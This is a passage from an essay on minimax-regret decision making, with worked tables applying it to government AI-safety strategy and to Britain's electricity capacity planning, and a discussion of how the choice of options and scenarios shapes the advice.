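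Authors differ over which policies the oracle may use. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, let policymakers rule out some policies in advance, for reasons such as budgets or fairness, and measure regret against the best policy that remains. Zhang, Luo and He (2026), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes*, also choose from a restricted set but don't restrict the oracle. The difference wouldn't matter if the true state of the world were known, because the benchmark would be the same for every policy. When several states are possible, an unrestricted oracle can raise the benchmark more in some states than in others, as the pause does.

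An oracle can also be out of reach because people don't know enough to match it. In *Policy Learning with Weak Signals*, Koch, Chou and colleagues (2026) consider a company that runs an experiment and then decides which of many groups of users should get a new feature. The oracle gives it to exactly the groups that benefit. The company could do the same if it knew which groups those were, but its estimates are too noisy to tell. Koch and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret doesn't shrink as the number of groups grows. If effects can be at least three-quarters as large as the typical error in an estimate, the regret stays at about 0.17 times that error. Minimax regret still gives sensible advice, which is to give the feature to the groups whose estimated benefit is positive. If similar groups respond similarly, the company can pool their data and the regret falls towards zero, so whether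 the oracle's result is achievable depends on that assumption.

Jin and colleagues also look for the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a fixed baseline, such as treating nobody. Suppose we know only that training changes a person's income by between −$1,000 and +$3,000. Minimax regret recommends training, because the most a person could lose by training is $1,000, while the most they could miss out on by not training is $3,000. The baseline rule recommends against training because it considers only the possible $1,000 loss. Jin and colleagues call this rule more conservative because it avoids intervening when the direction of the effect is unclear. Applied to AI, it would favour whichever strategy counted as not intervening.

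### The case for counting only what is feasible

Regret is supposed to measure what the decision maker gave up. A government that prepares moderately and then finds that safety needed more work has lost 30 points by not preparing heavily. If a pause was never on offer, it is hard to see how the government gave up the further 20 points that a pause would have gained. Manski's principle that advice should fit the choice people actually face supports the same conclusion. So does an interpretation by Opocher, in which worst-case regret is the most a policymaker might have to pay to compensate people for wrong decisions. It would be odd to owe compensation for not providing something that nobody could have provided.

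Ideals also have no natural limit. Someone could list an imaginary option with a payoff of 100 in every scenario. The largest regret of any real option would then be 100 minus its worst payoff, so minimax regret would become maximin and produce a three-way tie in the AI table.

These objections apply to ideals that require powers the government lacks, but have less force against ideals that require only knowledge. Even in the original table, no single option achieves every benchmark, because doing so would require knowing which scenario was coming, and the rule is meant to measure the loss from not knowing. The programme with a payoff of 95 is a harder case, because the government lacks only knowledge, but the programme was not on its list of options.

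It is harder still to decide whether M should include options that the decision maker has already lost. Halpern and Leung report the view that caring about lost options is irrational and that M should contain only what is still available. They reply with the example of a student with an exam in two days, who plans to study and then puts it off if lost options are dropped from M, but doesn't procrastinate if they are kept. More generally, they prove that keeping lost options in M prevents such reversals when the decision maker learns nothing new.

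The same thing could happen with a pause. A government that could join one today would choose heavy preparation. If it then lost that chance and dropped the pause from M, it would switch to moderate preparation, doing less about the danger because it had one fewer way to deal with it.

### The dispute over a global halt

The case for keeping the pause in the benchmark is that people disagree about whether it is feasible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that believes building superintelligence with current methods would probably cause human extinction, thinks it could be. MIRI's AI governance *Summary*, updated in 2026, concludes that a global halt is the only sufficient response. It proposes that governments enforce the halt by monitoring the advanced chips used to build AI, restricting publication of algorithms that would reduce the need for those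 chips, and steering key researchers towards safer work. If a halt is not yet politically feasible, MIRI wants governments to first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop AI development. It argues that countries could do this without agreeing that a halt is needed, and that a disaster serious enough to act as a warning might later create the will to use it.

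Sceptics doubt that countries would keep such an agreement or could check that others were keeping it, which is the worry behind the forum post *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*. Even some people who think a well-enforced permanent halt would be the best outcome leave it out of their comparisons as unrealistic.

The disagreement is partly about technology. MIRI says that controlling chips is promising because the supply chain is brittle, and that it would become much less so if the supply chain expanded before governments acted. Better algorithms could also let developers manage with far fewer chips, which is why MIRI wants to restrict their publication. Both points suggest that a pause may be feasible now but not in a few years. It may instead be infeasible now and feasible later, if governments spend those years building the means to verify it.

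The rest of the disagreement is about what governments are willing to do, where the word "infeasible" can mislead. If two leading countries each leave a pause off their list of options because the other would never agree, each helps make the other's forecast true. Removing the pause also lowers the regret of doing less, so a government that prefers moderate preparation can make that choice look better by declaring a pause impossible. The feasible benchmark therefore needs the same scrutiny as the ideal one.

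Whether a verified global pause can serve as a benchmark depends on who is choosing. A single government can't choose one, because that takes other countries' consent, but it can propose one, negotiate, pay for inspection technology or help to build an off switch. A coalition of all the countries able to build advanced AI might be able to choose the pause itself. An analysis addressed to the coalition can use 100 as the benchmark in the third scenario, but one addressed to a single government needs a payoff for trying to bring the pause about.

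### An attempted pause is a different option

Suppose a government thinks that an attempted pause has a 10 percent chance of holding. The payoff of attempting it is then 10 percent of the payoff of a pause that holds plus 90 percent of the payoff of whatever follows a failure. This assumes a payoff scale on which a 10 percent chance of 100 is worth 10. The result depends heavily on the fallback:

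| Payoff of attempting a pause | No transformative AI | Safe without special effort | Safe only with preparation | Doom whatever we do | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls back on moderate preparation | 41 | 85 | 55 | 0 | 25 |
| Falls back on full speed | 45.5 | 94 | 10 | 0 | 70 |

Neither version beats the original benchmark in any scenario, so the largest regrets of the old options return to 80, 30 and 35. If a failed attempt leaves the government with moderate preparation and no further losses, attempting the pause is the best option, with a largest regret of 25. If failure leads to a full-speed race, attempting the pause does much worse than moderate preparation. The sceptics' best argument may therefore concern the consequences of a failed pause, such as lost trust or a head start for a rival that cheated, more than the chance of failure.

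An analyst might instead treat success as part of the scenario, and split each future into one where an attempted pause would hold and one where it would collapse. This restores the ideal benchmark in full. Where safety needs preparation and the pause would hold, the benchmark is 100 and moderate preparation has a regret of 50, so heavy preparation is again the minimax-regret choice, even if the chance of the pause holding is one in a million. Weighting the payoff by the probability that the pause holds avoids this, but it brings a probability into a method meant to work without them.

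The two sides may not need to agree on that probability. With moderate preparation as the fallback, minimax regret recommends attempting the pause whenever its chance of holding is above zero and below 40 percent, so someone who puts the chance at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 35 percent would get the same advice. Between 40 and 70 percent it recommends moderate preparation, and above 70 percent heavy preparation. Strangely, a better chance of success counts against trying, because a pause that holds causes large regret if AI would have been safe anyway. At a 40 percent chance, the regret of attempting one in that scenario reaches 30, the same as moderate preparation's largest regret. With full speed as the fallback, attempting the pause does not beat moderate preparation at any chance up to 85 percent, and ties with it only at 50 percent.

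## How many scenarios actually decide the result?

Minimax-regret advice depends on the scenarios as well as the options, but most scenarios on a long list usually don't affect it. In the original AI table, the largest regrets are 30 for moderate preparation, 35 for heavy preparation and 80 for full speed. Keeping only "no transformative AI" and "safe only with preparation" would leave all three numbers unchanged, so moderate preparation would still win. It would also still win if fifty scenarios were added, as long as its regret was at most 30 in each, because extra scenarios can't lower the other options' largest regrets.

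Removing a scenario is simpler than removing an option. Each scenario's benchmark depends only on the payoffs in that scenario, so removing one scenario leaves the regrets in the others unchanged.

### Two curves that cross

Anderson and Zachary prove a general result, their Lemma 3, for decisions that consist of n numbers, such as the amounts to spend on n programmes. The lemma has three conditions:

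- Any mixture of two allowed decisions is also allowed, so the set of decisions is convex.
- In each scenario, the decisions whose regret stays below any given level also form a convex set. When the decision is a single number, this means that the regret curve has one valley. It falls until the best decision for that scenario and rises afterwards.
- Whichever scenarios the analyst keeps, exactly one decision has the smallest maximum regret.

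The conclusion is that **some set of at most n + 1 scenarios gives the same minimax-regret decision as the full list.**

When the decision is a single number, at most two scenarios determine the recommendation. Each scenario's regret can be drawn as a curve on the same graph. The largest regret at each decision is the height of the highest curve, and the rule recommends the decision where that height is lowest. If the highest curve there sloped downwards to the right and no other curve reached the same height, moving slightly to the right would reduce the largest regret. So a second curve must cross the first there, rising to the right. Moving left increases regret in one scenario and moving right increases it in the other, so these two scenarios give the same answer on their own. The analyst could delete all the other curves, which pass through or below the crossing.

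A decision that consists of two numbers is a point on a plane. At the minimax-regret point, a small move in any direction must fail to lower regret in at least one of the scenarios where regret is highest. Each of these scenarios rules out roughly half of the directions, so it can take three to rule out all of them. With n numbers to choose, it can take n + 1.

Anderson and Zachary also identify which scenarios matter in a common type of problem. In these problems, each future has its own level of demand for several services, and the cost of a plan depends on the gap between capacity and demand, plus a fixed price per unit of capacity. Their Lemma 5 shows that if one future's demands are a weighted average of the demands in other futures, deleting that future never changes the decision, so only the futures at the edges of the range can affect it.

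### The British electricity case

Each year, Britain's electricity system operator recommends how much generating capacity the government should secure for a coming winter. In 2015 the operator was National Grid, and its *Electricity Capacity Report* that year covered the winter of 2019–20. National Grid considered five core scenarios, with different assumptions about demand and the development of the electricity system, and 14 "sensitivities", smaller variations such as a harsher winter or less renewable generation.

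For each of the 19, it calculated the cost of securing x megawatts (MW) as:

**cost = £17,000 × expected shortfall in megawatt-hours (MWh) + £49,000 × x.**

The £17,000 is the value of lost load, an estimate of what a megawatt-hour of missing supply costs consumers. The £49,000 is the yearly cost of a megawatt of new capacity. As capacity is added, its cost rises at a steady rate and the expected shortfall falls roughly exponentially, so each scenario's total cost curve has a single minimum.

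*Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (Zachary, 2016) reworked the calculation and found a minimax-regret answer of 47.8 gigawatts (GW). Only two of the 19 scenarios determine this answer, a low-demand version of Slow Progression and a cold-weather version of Consumer Power, whose regret curves cross at 47.8 GW. The other 17, including all five core scenarios, have no effect. National Grid recommended 47.9 GW because it considered only 19 possible capacities, each just enough for one of the scenarios. Zachary considers the difference negligible.

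A formula shows why the other scenarios drop out. Suppose the cost in scenario i is b_i × e^(−λx) + c × x, where b_i is the size of the risk, λ is how quickly extra capacity reduces it, and c is the price of capacity. If b_1 is the smallest risk and b_n the largest, the minimax-regret capacity is:

**x = (1/λ) × log[ λ(b_n − b_1) / (c(log b_n − log b_1)) ]**

Only the smallest and largest risks affect the answer. If the largest risk is ten times the smallest, the minimax-regret capacity is about 59 percent of the way from the best capacity for the mildest scenario to the best capacity for the worst. It is more than halfway because the cost of a shortage rises faster than the cost of a surplus. Someone minimising expected cost would choose the same capacity if they gave the worst scenario a probability of 32 percent and the mildest 68 percent. Zachary found the same split in the British case,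 with 32 percent on the cold-weather sensitivity and 68 percent on the low-demand one.

In this case, relying on two scenarios did little harm. Averaging the costs of the five core scenarios with equal weights gives 47.7 GW, and averaging all 19 gives 48.0 GW. National Grid had to exclude the energy department's core scenario because National Grid's advice had to be independent of government. This did not change the minimax-regret answer, but it moved the result from averaging the core scenarios from 47.7 to 48.0 GW, so averaging was more sensitive here. Zachary attributes the close agreement to regret curves that were nearly shifted copies of one another, with scenarios spread fairly evenly between the extremes. The two methods might not agree as closely if the scenarios were bunched toward one extreme.

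The choice of payoffs mattered more. According to the Panel of Technical Experts' *Final Report on National Grid's Electricity Capacity Report* (2015), valuing lost load at £10,000 per MWh instead of £17,000 would have cut the recommendation by 0.9 GW. The panel, specialists the government appoints to check the work each year, also objected to treating a very cold winter as equal to the other scenarios, because the legal reliability standard already accounts for cold winters. That standard is a long-run average of three hours a year in which supply falls short. National Grid replied that an average can hide one terrible year, and that it had only ten years of comparable data. Tests showed that weighting the scenarios would not have made a material difference that year, but a scenario of the disputed type supplied one of the two deciding curves.

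### What happened to the method afterwards

Anderson and Zachary report that their analysis led to thorough checks in National Grid's 2017 report, and that the recommendation proved robust. The Panel of Technical Experts (2017) describes a trial in which National Grid added very unlikely events, with explicit probabilities, to the usual calculation. This made little difference, because the events' low probabilities largely offset their high costs. By contrast, the panel had found a year earlier that giving less weight to the more extreme sensitivities already on the list could change the result substantially. It also warned that planners who feared blackouts would be tempted to include as wide a range of events as they could imagine, at consumers' expense.

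By 2021 a different pair of scenarios decided the result. The Panel of Technical Experts wrote in its *Report on the National Grid ESO Electricity Capacity Report 2021* (2021) that the outcome essentially depended on the most pessimistic and the most optimistic cases. The first assumed that a lot of contracted capacity would fail to appear, and the second that much more capacity than expected would be available. Anderson and Zachary describe the panel as concerned about how extreme these cases were. The panel also wrote that both effects had become so large that the capacity market might not be working properly, which would undermine the modelling assumptions.

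The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which has taken over the task, still uses minimax regret but relies on it less. It handles more of the uncertainty with statistical simulations and includes fewer sensitivities in the regret calculation. Since 2025 it has also added a "risk premium" to the minimax-regret answer. In 2026 the premium was 0.4 GW of the 5.0 GW that NESO recommended buying in the auction a year ahead of delivery. The Panel of Technical Experts' *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) explains that the sparser list of scenarios made the premium necessary, and that NESO chose its size to keep reliability in line with the previous year's recommendation. In effect, the shorter list gave a less cautious answer than planners were used to, and they corrected it by hand. The panel wants the method to become fully statistical, but acknowledges that there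 is no clear framework for this yet.

### One number for AI safety

Suppose a government has to choose what share of its AI budget to spend on safety. Its advisers study five futures in which the best shares would be 2, 10, 15, 20 and 50 percent. In each future, regret is 1 point for every percentage point the chosen share is above or below the best one. These numbers are again invented.

The minimax-regret share is 26 percent, halfway between 2 and 50, and its largest regret is 24. The three moderate futures have no influence on it. The advisers could add thousands more futures with best shares between 2 and 50 percent without changing the answer, as long as regret worked in the same way. Dropping the 50 percent future would lower the answer to 11 percent, and dropping the 2 percent future would raise it to 30 percent.

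For someone who follows this rule, the recommended safety spending therefore depends on the two extreme scenarios, one in which AI progress stalls and one in which AI is extremely hard to make safe. People who agree about all the moderate futures can still reach very different recommendations if they disagree about these two. Research on the moderate futures may help the government design its safety programme, but it can't change the recommended share.

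The futures with the lowest and highest best shares do not always decide the result, because how steeply regret rises matters too. Suppose the advisers add a future whose best share is 40 percent, but where each percentage point below that share adds 2 points of regret instead of 1. At 26 percent, its regret is 28, above the current maximum of 24. This future replaces the 50 percent one as a deciding future, and the recommended share rises to about 27 percent.

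The single-valley condition may also fail for AI. If a future needs a 30 percent share and any less achieves nothing, regret rises as the share grows from 0 towards 30 percent, because the money is wasted, then drops at 30 percent. This curve has two low points, so the lemma no longer guarantees that two futures are enough.

### Yes-or-no choices can depend on more scenarios

The lemma also doesn't cover a choice from a finite list, which planners often face because they can't build half a project. Anderson and Zachary give another example with three projects whose costs add up, but with five scenarios. If partial projects were possible, the lemma would apply with n = 3, and at most four scenarios would matter. All five matter here because each project must be built in full or not at all. The table shows the regret of each combination, and the last column gives the planner's choice if that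 row were removed.

| Regret | None | X | Y | Z | X, Y | X, Z | Y, Z | All | Choice without this scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 6 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 6 | X and Y |
| Scenario B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 10 | All three |
| Scenario C | 9 | 13 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 12 | 0 | 4 | X and Z |
| Scenario D | 6 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 6 | Y |
| Scenario E | 9 | 7 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 1 | Z |
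| **Largest regret** | **9** | 13 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 10 | – |

With all five scenarios, the planner builds nothing. Deleting any one scenario changes the choice, and the five new choices are all different. For example, building X and Y has a regret above 9 only in scenario A, so without that scenario its largest regret drops to 6 and the planner chooses it.

An option wins outright if every rival has a scenario in which that rival's regret is above the winner's largest regret. Keeping one such scenario for each rival preserves the result, so a menu of m options needs at most m − 1 scenarios. The eight combinations here could have needed as many as seven. The AI table has three options and needs two scenarios, one that eliminates full speed and one that eliminates heavy preparation.

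### Deleting scenarios one at a time

Anyone with the regret table can check which scenarios a recommendation depends on. Cross out one scenario, find each option's largest regret among those that remain, and see whether the winner changes. Then put the scenario back and repeat the process with the next one. No regrets need recalculating. For the original AI table, the results are:

| Scenario deleted | Full speed | Moderate preparation | Heavy preparation | Choice |
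|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | **30** | 35 | Moderate preparation |
| No transformative AI | 80 | 30 | **20** | Heavy preparation |
| Safe without special effort | 80 | **30** | 35 | Moderate preparation |
| Safe only with preparation | **0** | 10 | 35 | Full speed |
| Doom whatever we do | 80 | **30** | 35 | Moderate preparation |

A scenario can affect the result even if the winning decision has low regret there. Moderate preparation has a regret of only 5 if transformative AI never arrives, but the result depends on that scenario because heavy preparation has its largest regret there. Under the conditions of Lemma 3, a scenario can matter only if the recommended decision has its largest regret there, which makes the check easier.

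The test can miss scenarios that nearly duplicate each other. Suppose the advisers in the budget example had also listed a future with a best share of 49 percent. Deleting that future would leave the answer at 26 percent, and deleting the 50 percent one instead would lower it only to 25.5 percent. Deleting both would lower it to 11 percent. It therefore helps to also try removing similar scenarios as a group, particularly at the ends of the range.

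## Does it matter how finely the future is divided into scenarios?

An analyst who has chosen which futures to consider must still decide how many scenarios to divide each one into. Suppose an adviser splits the scenario "safe only with preparation" in two, because AI systems might pursue the wrong goals or criminals might turn them into weapons. Each strategy has the same payoff in both new scenarios as in the original: 0 for full speed, 50 for moderate preparation and 80 for heavy preparation. The split adds no information about which strategy works better, but it changes which one equal-weight averaging recommends.

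| | Average payoff, original list | Average payoff, "safe only with preparation" listed twice | Largest regret on either list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 37.5 | 30 | 80 |
| Moderate preparation | **46.25** | 47 | **30** |
| Heavy preparation | 43.75 | **51** | 35 |

Heavy preparation now wins on average because the future that favours it fills two of the five places on the list instead of one of four. An adviser who preferred full speed could make that option win by listing "safe without special effort" five times. Under minimax regret, moderate preparation wins in every case, because a copied scenario has the same regrets as the original and so leaves each option's largest regret unchanged.

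### The principle of insufficient reason

Equal-weight averaging rests on the principle of insufficient reason, under which people with no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should treat them as equally probable. The rule is often named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, trace the idea to the first probability calculations of Pascal and Fermat.

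The principle depends on how people count the possibilities. In the eighteenth century Jean d'Alembert considered the chance of getting at least one head in two tosses of a coin. A head on the first toss is enough, so he counted three cases (heads; tails then heads; tails then tails) and concluded that the chance was 2/3. The right answer is 3/4, because the first case is as likely as the other two together.

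Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, discusses d'Alembert's mistake but defends the principle. The argument has three steps:

1. Take a strategy with n results in n scenarios, and move every result along by one scenario, so that the last goes to the first. Someone who prefers one arrangement to another must think some scenarios likelier than others. A person who is completely ignorant should therefore find all n arrangements equally good.
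2. Let a fair lottery pick one of the n arrangements. Since each is as good as the original, the lottery is too.
3. Under the lottery, each result has a probability of 1/n whichever scenario occurs. The ignorant person should therefore value the original strategy as if every scenario had a probability of 1/n.

Minimax regret conflicts with step 2, because a random choice between two equally ranked options can have a lower maximum regret than either option alone. People who accept all three steps still need to know which n scenarios to start from.

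Sinn's answer is to draw a tree and divide the probability equally at each fork. If "safe only with preparation" has a quarter of the probability and splits into two branches, each branch gets an eighth, and moderate preparation still has the highest average, 46.25. But the four AI scenarios fit more than one tree. If the first fork is whether transformative AI arrives, "no transformative AI" gets 1/2 and the other three scenarios get 1/6 each. Moderate preparation then averages 45.8, full speed 41.7 and heavy preparation 34.2. If the first fork is instead whether safety depends on preparation, "safe only with preparation" gets the 1/2, and heavy preparation has the highest average, 55.8, compared with 47.5 for moderate preparation.

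Sinn recommends that people who cannot choose between trees give each one equal weight. Savage had posed the problem with an urn that holds two balls, each white or black. Treating the three possible mixtures as equally likely gives a 1/3 chance of one ball of each colour, while treating the four ordered draws as equally likely gives 1/2. Sinn's method averages these to 5/12. Averaging the two AI trees puts moderate preparation narrowly ahead, 46.7 to 45. But the advice now depends on which trees are on the list, and somebody can always propose a third. Scenario lists also seldom cover every possibility, and Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Scenario Culture*, point out that probabilities are then ill-defined.

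### What it costs to ignore copies

In his study of choice without probabilities, Milnor made indifference to copies an axiom, meaning that adding a duplicate column to the payoff table should not change the ranking of the options. Puppe and Schlag explain that, under this axiom, describing the scenarios in more detail should not change preferences if the outcomes stay the same. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, thinks this condition captures complete ignorance better than any other. Arrow and Hurwicz build their theory around the same idea. Unlike most theories of subjective probability, it does not start from a fixed list of scenarios.

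The condition is more restrictive than it looks. Arrow and Hurwicz showed that if a ranking of options ignores duplicate scenarios and labels, never favours an option that is worse in every scenario, and doesn't change when other options are added or removed, it can depend only on each option's best and worst payoffs. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a short proof, shown below for payoffs of 0 and 100.

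One option has payoffs of 0, 0 and 100 in three scenarios, and another has payoffs of 0, 100 and 100. Since the scenarios' labels don't matter, the first option is as good as one with payoffs of 100, 0 and 0. When we compare this relabelled option with the second, the last two scenarios are duplicates, so we can merge them. This leaves payoffs of 100 and 0 against 0 and 100, which differ only in their labels, so the original two options are equally good. An option with payoffs of 0, 60 and 100 is at least as good as the first and no better than the second, so it must be equally good too, and the same is true for any middle payoff between 0 and 100.

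Minimax regret falls outside this theorem because its rankings depend on the menu of options, but it has a similar limitation. Once the menu is fixed, only an option's largest regret counts. An option that falls 30 points behind the best option in each of fifty futures ties with one that falls 30 points behind in a single future and matches the best option in the other 49. Equal-weight averaging would distinguish the two, but only by counting futures, so its results depend on how many futures someone listed. Because minimax regret uses only the largest regret, duplicating a scenario doesn't change its ranking, and only a few scenarios determine that ranking.

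Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, argues that every plausible rule depends on how people divide up the possibilities, so this is no special objection to averaging. The proof needs only three options:

| Payoff | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

For x and y, scenarios B and C are copies. Once they are merged, x gives 2 and 1 while y gives 1 and 2, so x and y are equally good. Swapping the labels of A and C turns y's payoffs into z's, so y and z are equally good too. If indifference carried over from one pair of options to the next, x and z would also be equally good, but z dominates x. Any rule that ignores copies and labels must therefore give up either this carry-over or the principle that a dominating option is better, though both look reasonable. Jaffray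 and Cohen (1980), in *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, accept that indifference does not always carry over.

Gustafsson notes that minimax regret's rankings depend on the menu of options, and that it can rank a dominated option level with the option that dominates it. Here all three options have a largest regret of 1, so they tie. Similarly, in the AI table, a wasteful version of moderate preparation with payoffs of 40, 85, 50 and 0 ties with the original. Both have a largest regret of 30, even though the wasteful version is worse in two scenarios and better in none. Analysts can avoid this by discarding dominated options before they apply the rule, as Dominitz and Manski do.

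### Splitting a scenario when the payoffs differ

More detailed scenarios rarely have identical payoffs. Suppose the adviser instead divides "safe only with preparation" according to how hard the safety problems are. Moderate preparation gets 70 if the problems are fairly easy and 30 if they are hard, which averages to the original 50. In both variants, full speed still gets 0 and heavy preparation 80.

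| Regret | No transformative AI | Safe without special effort | Safe only with preparation, easier problems | Safe only with preparation, harder problems | Doom whatever we do | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Moderate preparation | 5 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Heavy preparation | 35 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **35** |

Moderate preparation's largest regret rises from 30 to 50, so minimax regret now favors heavy preparation. A much smaller difference between the variants would have been enough to change the advice, since payoffs of 56 and 44 give moderate preparation a regret of 36. Every strategy's expected payoff stays the same if the original scenario had a 25 percent chance and each variant now has 12.5 percent.

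Splitting a scenario this way can raise an option's largest regret but can't lower it, provided each option's original payoff is the average of its payoffs in the variants. Choosing the best option separately for each variant does at least as well on average as choosing one for all of them, so an option's regret in the original scenario can't exceed its average regret across the variants, which can't exceed its largest. The increase tends to be greatest for options whose payoffs vary most between variants.

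The original payoff of 50 may depend on a probability. Perhaps moderate preparation either solves the safety problem, for a payoff of 80, or fails and ends in disaster, for a payoff of 0. A payoff of 50 then means that it has a five-in-eight chance of working. An analyst who refuses to use probabilities cannot calculate the 50 and must list success and failure as separate scenarios. Moderate preparation then has a largest regret of 80, the same as full speed. A rule without probabilities therefore has no neutral way to merge scenarios, although every short list of scenarios requires merging some.

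To settle how finely to divide the future, Gustafsson considers a principle that treats two scenarios as distinct if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. The principle has to cover all possible options, because otherwise the list of scenarios would depend on which options were being compared. Gustafsson warns that this would probably greatly increase the number of scenarios. For example, the wrong-goals and criminal-misuse scenarios have the same outcomes under all three strategies, but the principle would separate them because a programme that only protected AI systems from theft would do far better in one than in the other.

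### Does minimax regret amount to equal weights?

Because minimax regret ignores how scenarios are labelled, people sometimes assume that it gives much the same answer as treating every scenario as equally likely. With two options and two scenarios, the two methods always agree. Suppose option x beats option y by 7 points in one scenario, and y beats x by 5 in the other. The largest regret is 5 for x and 7 for y, so minimax regret picks x. The average also favours x, because its lead is larger than y's.

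With three scenarios, minimax regret and the average can disagree. Gustafsson uses these same leads, with payoffs of 8 and 2 for x and 1 and 7 for y, and then splits the second scenario into two copies. The average now favours y by 5 to 4, because y's 5-point lead counts twice. The largest regret is still 5 for x and 7 for y, so minimax regret still picks x.

With three options, the one that minimax regret picks can rank last under equal weights. In Anderson and Zachary's example, mentioned earlier, x costs 4, 3 and 3 across the three scenarios, y costs 0, 5 and 2, and z costs 5, 0 and 0. Minimax regret picks x, but under equal weights x has the highest average cost, at 3.33 compared with 2.33 for y and 1.67 for z.

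Unequal weights do not help either. To see why, let p_A, p_B and p_C be the probabilities of the three scenarios. For x to have the lowest expected cost, it must cost no more on average than y and no more than z:

- **Against y:** 4p_A + 3p_B + 3p_C ≤ 5p_B + 2p_C, which is possible only if p_A is at most 1/3.
- **Against z:** 4p_A + 3p_B + 3p_C ≤ 5p_A, which is possible only if p_A is at least 3/4.

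No probability satisfies both conditions.

The mismatch cannot go this far when planners can choose any amount on a scale and costs are convex, meaning that each extra unit saves less or costs more than the one before. Anderson and Zachary cite a result by Shapiro and Kleywegt that, under conditions like these, some set of probabilities reproduces the minimax choice. Those probabilities may be far from equal; in the British electricity case, they were zero for 17 of the 19 scenarios.

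### Which weakness matters more for AI?

People who worry about AI have described particular disasters at length, including several versions of how humans could lose control of it, while "no transformative AI this century" often gets one sentence. The table in this example is also uneven, since three of its four scenarios describe what happens if transformative AI arrives, and one covers every future in which it doesn't.

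Equal-weight averaging handles finer divisions of the future badly, because each disaster scenario added to the list takes probability away from all the others. The distortion is easy to see, and an analyst can reduce it fairly easily by merging scenarios with identical payoffs, or by setting a weight for each broad future and dividing that weight among its variants. The weights will be open to dispute, but splitting a future further will no longer affect the result if its average payoffs stay the same.

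Minimax regret assigns no weights for the variants of a scenario to share, so its sensitivity to detail is the more serious problem for AI strategy. It is also harder to spot, because a carefully subdivided scenario looks like better analysis, and sometimes is. In Dominitz and Manski's framework, the list of states expresses what the decision maker knows, and learning that moderate preparation fails badly against hard safety problems is a good reason to reconsider it. The problem arises when analysts look for the bad variants of one future but not of another.

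Suppose the advisers split "safe only with preparation" into two variants, and moderate preparation gets 60 in one and 40 in the other. Moderate preparation's largest regret becomes 40, so heavy preparation, at 35, becomes the minimax-regret choice. If the advisers also split "no transformative AI", heavy preparation might get 25 in a variant where its safety work also improves ordinary software and 5 in one where the slowdown makes a country lose its technology industry. Heavy preparation's largest regret would then be 45, and moderate preparation would be the minimax-regret choice again.

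Wheatcroft and colleagues report that experts often recommend at most three to five scenarios, each clearly distinct from the others. This limits duplication, but it also means that each entry in the regret table summarises many different futures. Before relying on a minimax-regret result, an analyst can therefore take each scenario where an option has its largest regret, split it into a better and a worse variant for that option, and check whether the recommended option changes.

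## What happens to scenarios in which every strategy fails?

Copying "doom whatever we do" would not change minimax-regret advice, and neither would deleting it. It is a futile scenario, meaning one in which every option on the menu gives about the same bad result. All three strategies have a payoff of 0 there, so the benchmark is 0 and so is each regret. Scoring the disaster at −1,000 would make no difference, because the benchmark would fall to −1,000 as well. For maximin, the column matters a great deal:

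| | Worst payoff with the doom column | Worst payoff without it | Largest regret, with or without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Moderate preparation | 0 | **45** | **30** |
| Heavy preparation | 0 | 15 | 35 |

Maximin picks moderate preparation until we add the column in which every strategy fails. The three strategies then tie, and the rule gives no advice. Econometricians face the same problem when studying how to choose between a new policy and the status quo. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, note that if both the policy and the status quo could turn out arbitrarily badly, typically every way of using the data is optimal under maximin.

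Comparing the second-worst payoffs would break the tie in favour of moderate preparation. Extreme risk aversion gives the same answer. Anderson and Zachary consider someone who values a payoff z at 1 − e^(−kz) and maximises the expected value of that quantity. As k grows, the worst scenario outweighs the others, however unlikely it is. But a scenario that is equally bad under every option adds the same amount to each option's expected value, so it doesn't affect the choice for any finite k. With a large k, this person chooses moderate preparation, and the three options tie only in the limit as k goes to infinity.

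The doom column also doesn't affect how expected value ranks the strategies, because every strategy has the same payoff in it. Someone who puts doom at 10 percent and someone who puts it at 90 percent will choose the same strategy if they agree on the relative odds of the other three scenarios. The choice matters less to the second person, though. If the other three scenarios are equally likely, moderate preparation leads heavy preparation by 3 points when doom is at 10 percent and by a third of a point when it is at 90 percent.

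### Futility depends on the menu

The verified global pause had a payoff of 0 in the doom scenario, on the assumption that a pause able to avert doom would be a different option. Suppose the government now considers that option. Its payoffs in the first three scenarios are still 5, 40 and 100, but its payoff in the doom scenario is 70, because it gives researchers time to abandon the methods that would have led to disaster.

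| Regret | No transformative AI | Safe without special effort | Safe only with preparation | Doom whatever we do | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 0 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Moderate preparation | 5 | 10 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Heavy preparation | 35 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Verified global pause | 45 | 60 | 0 | 0 | **60** |

The name "doom unless there is a pause" now fits the last scenario, which decides the result. Without it, heavy preparation would win with a largest regret of 35. The pause wins only if its payoff in the doom scenario is above 60. If that payoff is below 50, heavy preparation wins, and if it is between 50 and 60, heavy and moderate preparation tie.

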